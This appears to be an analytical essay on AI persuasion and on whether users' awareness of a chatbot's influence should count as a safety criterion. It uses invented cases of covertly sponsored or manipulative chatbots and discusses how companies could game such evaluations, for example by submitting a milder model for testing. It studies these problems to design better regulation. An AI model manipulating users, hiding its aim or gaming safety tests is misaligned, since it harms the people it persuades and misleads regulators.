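Many AI companies mention manipulation in documents they publish about their models. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a dangerous capability in its Preparedness Framework until April 2025. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Under the 2025 Model Spec, models should not steer people to pursue an agenda of the model's own, whether by psychological manipulation, by hiding relevant facts or by emphasising one side. It's less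 clear how this applies to Ruth's chatbot, whose agenda came from whoever wrote its instructions.

The new constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 describes the character and behaviour the company wants them to have. It tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning. As a rule of thumb, it treats influence Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

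This is a sensible check on a model's methods, but it doesn't depend on what the person knows. A model could be willing to explain how it was influencing Ruth, but she might never ask. To test whether such explanations help people, researchers could have the model list, after each conversation, the ways it tried to influence the participant. They could check the list against the log, then show it to a random half of participants before asking the counterfactual question. If the list helps, the attribution gap should be smaller in that half.

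Both companies revise these documents often, so the current wording may differ from the versions described here. Those versions are instructions for how models should behave, and following them wouldn't require evidence about what users noticed.

| Rule or test | What it looks at | What evidence would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | The technique, its aim or effect, and the harm; awareness matters mainly for subliminal techniques | For a breach: a banned technique likely to distort decisions and cause significant harm |
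| EU code of practice | The model's ability to manipulate on a large scale, especially when people can't detect it | A rigorous evaluation and a justified decision that the risk is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind's study | The technique and the effect | How often the model uses manipulative tactics, and changes in belief and behaviour compared with reading cards |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) | The model's aim and technique | Conversations in which the model doesn't pursue an agenda of its own |
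| Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | The technique, and whether the model would be comfortable disclosing it | Conversations in which the model uses only influence it would disclose |

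## Whether preserved self-knowledge should count as a safety criterion

Regulators could make attributional accuracy a new safety criterion. Before releasing a persuasive AI, a company would have to show that people who talk to it can still tell whether, how much and why their views changed. Whether this is a good idea depends on what such self-knowledge is useful for.

### When the AI turns out to be wrong

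Suppose the chatbot tells Ruth that insulating a typical house cuts its heating bill by 40%. She repeats the point in her own words, and a week later she thinks she worked it out from her own bills. The company then discovers that the real figure is closer to 10%, and writes to everyone who used the chatbot that month to say that some of its energy figures were wrong. Ruth reads the message but supports net zero as strongly as before, because as far as she knows, none of her reasons came from the chatbot.

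A more specific message from the company, saying that insulation saves 10% and not 40%, would have worked better because Ruth could have corrected the number without remembering where she got it. But people often keep a conclusion after forgetting the figure behind it. If Ruth has only a feeling that net zero won't cost households much, even the specific message may seem irrelevant to her. To reconsider, she needs to know that her view rested on the insulation figure, or at least on something the chatbot told her.

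Self-knowledge also helps people hold the right party responsible. If Ruth's brother spends £8,000 on insulation because she told him about the 40%, he will blame her and she will blame herself. The conversation log would show who was at fault, but nobody will look at it unless they suspect the chatbot. Companies and regulators rely partly on complaints to find faulty products, and people don't complain about mistakes they think are their own.

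### Hidden influence and self-government

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. They accept that this can cost people money, but think the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life.

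Secrecy matters here because people who know about an attempt to influence them can take it into account. If Ruth knows that the chatbot is trying to persuade her to support net zero, she can discount what it tells her, look up the other side or end the chat. Otherwise, she makes up her mind without a fact she would probably have wanted.

This is a good reason to care about steering detection, but a weaker reason to care about the attribution gap. If Ruth knows that the chatbot is campaigning but underestimates its effect on her by six points, she has still had the chance to be on her guard. The definition also requires the chatbot to exploit a weakness, so one that hides its aim but gives Ruth only sound arguments may not count as manipulating her.

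Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, argues that a person's attitude isn't autonomous if learning how they acquired it would make them disown it. Christman imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, a memory she had suppressed. If the discovery would make her reject her devotion, it was never autonomous. Disliking the history isn't enough, since someone can think their upbringing was too strict and still accept how they turned out.

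To apply this test to Ruth, researchers would tell her everything about the chatbot's instructions. Her support for net zero passes if she keeps it because the arguments hold up, even if she is annoyed. It fails if she says she believed the chatbot only because she thought it was neutral, and no longer wants the view it gave her.

Ruth could therefore pass the test without knowing anything about how the chatbot influenced her. The result depends on how she would react if she found out, and Christman says explicitly that the test doesn't require accurate self-knowledge. So it doesn't directly support a minimum score for attributional accuracy. It better supports revealing the influence afterwards and measuring how many people stand by their new view, as the bookshop experiment did when it told people which books were sponsored.

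Christman's original version of the theory, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), might give a different answer. One of its conditions, as quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy*, is that the person didn't resist the desire as it developed, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention to how it was developing. Ruth might have closed the window if she had known what the chatbot was doing, yet be glad now that she didn't. Her support would then fail the earlier test and pass the later one. Christman also left open in 1991 whether the theory applies to beliefs as well as desires, and support for a climate policy involves both.

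### Forgetting where beliefs came from

Hardly anyone remembers where they learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and nobody thinks they should stop believing it. People seem justified in keeping many beliefs after forgetting the evidence for them, but it's hard to explain why. Philosophers call this the problem of forgotten evidence. If forgetting sources is normal even for true beliefs, a safety test that penalises it may be far too strict.

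The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes two possible explanations of why remembered beliefs are justified. One is that a remembered belief is justified if a reliable process produced or preserved it. The other is that seeming to remember something is itself a reason to believe it, unless there is reason to doubt it. The second explanation would support Ruth's belief that insulation saves a lot of money, since she seems to remember it. But it would also justify a belief that someone originally formed for no good reason, as long as they had forgotten that.

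The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people shouldn't try to keep track of why they first believed things. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) quotes his principle that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". Feldman (1989) explains in a review of Harman's book that, in his view, remembering the original justification for every belief would fill people's minds with information they don't need. Harman thought they should give up a belief only when they positively believe their reasons for it are no good. By that standard, Ruth does nothing wrong when she ignores the company's message.

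*Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that keeping a belief after its original evidence has been undermined is irrational. It relies on Harman's own rule, since someone told by researchers that the evidence was false has a positive reason to think their grounds were bad. But this doesn't obviously apply to Ruth, who doesn't realise that the correction is about her grounds. Her false belief survives even though she responds reasonably to everything she knows, so advising her to think harder wouldn't help much.

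Feldman thinks forgetting is often harmless because people acquire new reasons for old beliefs. Feldman couldn't remember the original reason for believing that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but knew that such beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had corrected this one recently. By contrast, someone who believes that next Sunday will be sunny, without a forecast or any such general reason, isn't justified. Ruth may think her position is like Feldman's because her ideas about household bills are usually right. But if a persuasive AI now supplies many of the ideas she takes for her own, her past record is a worse guide than she realises.

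Remembering where each belief came from also takes effort. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) quotes the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who thought it "intellectually extremely costly" to keep track of sources and pointed out that people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Suppose Ruth picks up 200 claims a year from chatbots and companies later withdraw 1% of them. She would have to remember 200 sources to catch two mistakes. *Harman's hardness arguments* (Millgram, 1991) warns against concluding that one way of revising beliefs must be rational because the alternative is too hard. Still, a safety rule that expected people to remember this much would be unrealistic.

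The chatbot could keep track of reasons much more easily than the person could. Doyle, a computer scientist, describes programs that record which beliefs depend on which reasons. When a reason is withdrawn, the program drops a belief only if no independent reason for it remains. Doyle argues that a system can record reasons without having to consult them constantly, and that people may prefer a system that reasons differently from them if it gives better results.

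A chatbot with such records could tell Ruth, "On 3 March I said that insulation cuts bills by 40%. The figure is nearer 10%." She wouldn't have to remember the claim, but she would still have to decide whether she supports net zero. She might, because she also thinks cleaner air would help her son's asthma. Requiring such records is better than requiring a memory test, though the company would have to store political conversations that some users would rather delete.

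### Further objections

Books and friends may leave people just as confused about what changed their minds as AI does. The comparison with a human-written article in the invented study could show whether this is true. If it is, holding AI to a higher standard seems unfair. A chatbot's reach is still a reason to check its facts and aims more carefully, especially since its owner can change what it argues for overnight. But neither fact shows that misjudging a chatbot's influence is worse than misjudging a friend's.

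Confabulation may also do some good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Puddifoot and Bortolotti, who argue that the mental processes behind certain false memories are "epistemically innocent" because they also make people more likely to have true beliefs. Bortolotti has similarly argued that when people can't know the real cause of a choice, an inaccurate explanation may be better than none, because it helps them see themselves as competent and coherent. If Ruth wrongly says that the energy figures convinced her, her friends can at least check those figures.

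But most of that benefit comes from having reasons at all. Ruth's friends could check the figures just as easily if she said, "These are good reasons for my view, though I'm not sure they're what changed it." A sensible criterion would allow this answer instead of requiring everyone to name the true cause.

Constantly asking people to examine themselves can do harm too. In Christman's example, a woman announces at breakfast that she has been reflecting on the value of her relationship. Her partner may be shaken even if she has decided she is more committed than ever. People can also reach the wrong conclusion when they reflect, as when Jude in Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure* persuades himself that his love for his cousin Sue is only friendly concern. A chatbot that questioned users about their motives after every conversation could make them doubt views they had good reason to hold.

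Another objection is that knowing about influence may not reduce it, and the experiments on labels and warnings gave mixed results. Awareness could still help people complain, or reconsider when a claim turns out to be false. But a company that makes users more aware of influence shouldn't be able to claim that this makes its product less persuasive.

The most serious objection is that the criterion could approve the wrong systems. An honest chatbot could convince a man to take his blood-pressure tablets by giving him good reasons, and within a month he might think it was his own idea. Another could openly ask a lonely man for his savings, make him feel guilty for hesitating, and get the money while he knows exactly what is happening. Some philosophers deny that such open pressure is manipulation, because the victim can see it, but the second chatbot is still far more harmful, and a test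 of self-knowledge would give it the better score. So such a test could only be used alongside separate tests for accuracy and harm.

### Four possible rules

How much this matters in practice depends on the rule. The two systems below are invented. Effects are in points on a 100-point scale of willingness to take the tablets (health adviser) or preference for the sponsored brand (shopping assistant).

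| | Health adviser | Shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Gives accurate reasons to take blood-pressure tablets | Recommends one brand of vacuum cleaner |
| Does it reveal its aim? | Yes, at the start | No, the manufacturer secretly pays for the recommendations |
| Experimental effect | 12 | 6 |
| Reported effect | 5 | 5 |
| Attribution gap | 7 | 1 |
| Users who noticed what it was promoting, allowing for false alarms | 90% | 15% |

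The adviser's patients find its reasons so convincing that they think they would have agreed anyway. The assistant's customers know that it influenced them, but most think it was impartial.

A fixed minimum score could require people to report at least half of the effect. That rule would wrongly fail the adviser, whose patients report 5 of 12 points (42%), and wrongly pass the assistant, whose customers report 5 of 6 (83%). If the rule instead required half of users to notice what the system was promoting, the adviser would pass and the assistant would fail. Before setting a number, a regulator would therefore have to decide whether it matters more that users underestimate the effect or that they don't notice what the system is promoting. If it chose the first, the attribution gap, a fixed limit in points would also favour weak persuasion, because people can't fail to report 7 points of a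 3-point effect.

The next option is to require that people do no worse than they would with a human or written source that has the same effect. The adviser would pass if a leaflet that also moved patients by 12 points left a gap of 7 or more. This seems fair, because it doesn't penalize the adviser for an ordinary human weakness. The assistant's result would depend on the comparison. It would probably fail against a shop worker who openly earns commission, if the measure was whether customers noticed the promotion, but it could easily pass against a magazine review that the manufacturer had secretly paid for. In the second case, the rule would excuse hidden advertising by AI because people already do it.

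This rule is also hard to test. If the best leaflet moves people by only 8 points, no leaflet can serve as a comparison for the adviser, which moves them by 12. No study can show that two gaps are exactly equal, so regulators would have to say how much larger the adviser's gap may be. Suppose they allow 2 extra points. If the true gaps are equal and people's guesses have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study would need about 2,450 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within the limit.

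A third rule would apply only to systems with an undisclosed aim, so it would exempt the adviser. The assistant's maker would have to show that most users realise what the assistant is promoting. Only 15% do, so the assistant would fail. This rule gives the right result in both cases and fits the concern about covert influence better than a rule about the attribution gap does.

Most companies would comply by disclosing the aim, which the rule should encourage. An aim should count as disclosed only if most users can say what it is when researchers ask them. A line in the terms and conditions, or a label that people don't take in, isn't enough.

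A system may also have an aim that nobody gave it. If a shopping assistant learned to favour one brand because its training rewarded sales, regulators would find the slant only in its recommendations. The rule would also miss harmful systems that disclose their aims, such as the one that tries to get the lonely man's savings, so those would need other rules.

The last option is to publish the results as a diagnostic, without a pass mark. Anyone reading both reports would see that the adviser has a large effect that people underestimate, though they understand its aim, while the assistant has a smaller effect that people recognise, though they don't understand its aim. But the assistant would still be sold, and few shoppers would read its report.

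| Rule | Health adviser | Shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People must report at least half of the effect | Fails | Passes |
| No worse than a human or written source with the same effect | Passes if a leaflet does no better | Depends on whether the comparison is also secretly sponsored |
| Requirement only for undisclosed aims | Exempt | Fails |
| Published diagnostic | Reports its results | Reports its results and stays on sale |

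A reasonable policy would combine the last two rules. Companies would have to show that users recognise any aim the system hasn't disclosed, and would publish the attribution gap and the source-memory results without having to reach a particular score. It would be useful to publish the comparison with a human or written source too, because a gap of 7 points means little until readers know how large a gap a leaflet would leave. There is too little evidence yet to justify a pass mark for the gap, and the adviser example shows how one could remove a good product from the market.

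### Raising the score without helping anyone

Once a score affects whether a company can sell its product, the company has a reason to improve the score in the easiest way. For the attribution gap, that would be to teach users to give the AI more credit. The health adviser could end every conversation by saying, "People often change their minds a lot after talking to me." If this added 7 points to everyone's estimate, patients would report an effect of 12 and the gap would fall from 7 to zero, but patients would be no better at recognising the AI's influence.

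Researchers can check whether a closing message leads people to exaggerate the AI's influence by adding the same message to a neutral chat. If people who talked about gardening then say that the conversation made them 7 points more willing to take tablets, the message has led them to exaggerate. Researchers can also test a milder version of the adviser. If its true effect is 4 points and people report 11, the gap (true effect minus reported effect) is −7. That result would pass a rule that set only an upper limit on the gap, so regulators should treat overestimates as errors too.

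Over-crediting the AI also does harm. A woman who had good reasons for her decision may come to credit the chatbot for it and trust her own judgement less. Some companies might welcome this, because people who believe an AI does their best thinking are likely to keep paying for it.

A company can also raise the score with empty disclosures. In the invented study, 45% of people said that the undisclosed chatbot favoured the policy, or about 35% after allowing for false alarms. Suppose the company then puts the banner "AI may influence your views" on all its chatbots. Now 75% say the persuasive chatbot favoured a side, but so do 60% of the people who used the neutral one. The company can advertise a rise from 45% to 75%, although the corrected figure, (75 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60), is still only about 38%. Asking people what the chatbot was promoting would make this harder, because a general banner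 doesn't give them the answer.

A company could also submit a milder chatbot for testing than the one it sells, or remind users of their first rating just before researchers ask them to recall it. Independent testers should use the released product and choose the questions themselves. The reminder is less clearly cheating, because a permanent display of someone's earlier view might help them with more than the test.

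Researchers can find out by testing what people do when a claim is withdrawn, as in Ruth's case. They would randomly include one claim in half of the conversations. A week later, a random half of participants would get a message saying that some of the chatbot's figures were wrong, without naming them. Suppose hearing the claim makes people 4 points more favourable if they don't get the message, and 3 points more favourable if they do. The withdrawal has then removed only a quarter of the claim's effect.

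The researchers could then repeat the test with a list showing who contributed each argument. If the withdrawal now removes 3 of the 4 points, the list has helped people reconsider. An empty banner probably wouldn't produce the same improvement. Teaching people to over-credit the chatbot might, but they would also abandon their own ideas, so the test should check whether people keep those. Researchers could use a figure that official statisticians have since revised, so that the correction is true, but they would still have to tell everyone at the end which figure was wrong.
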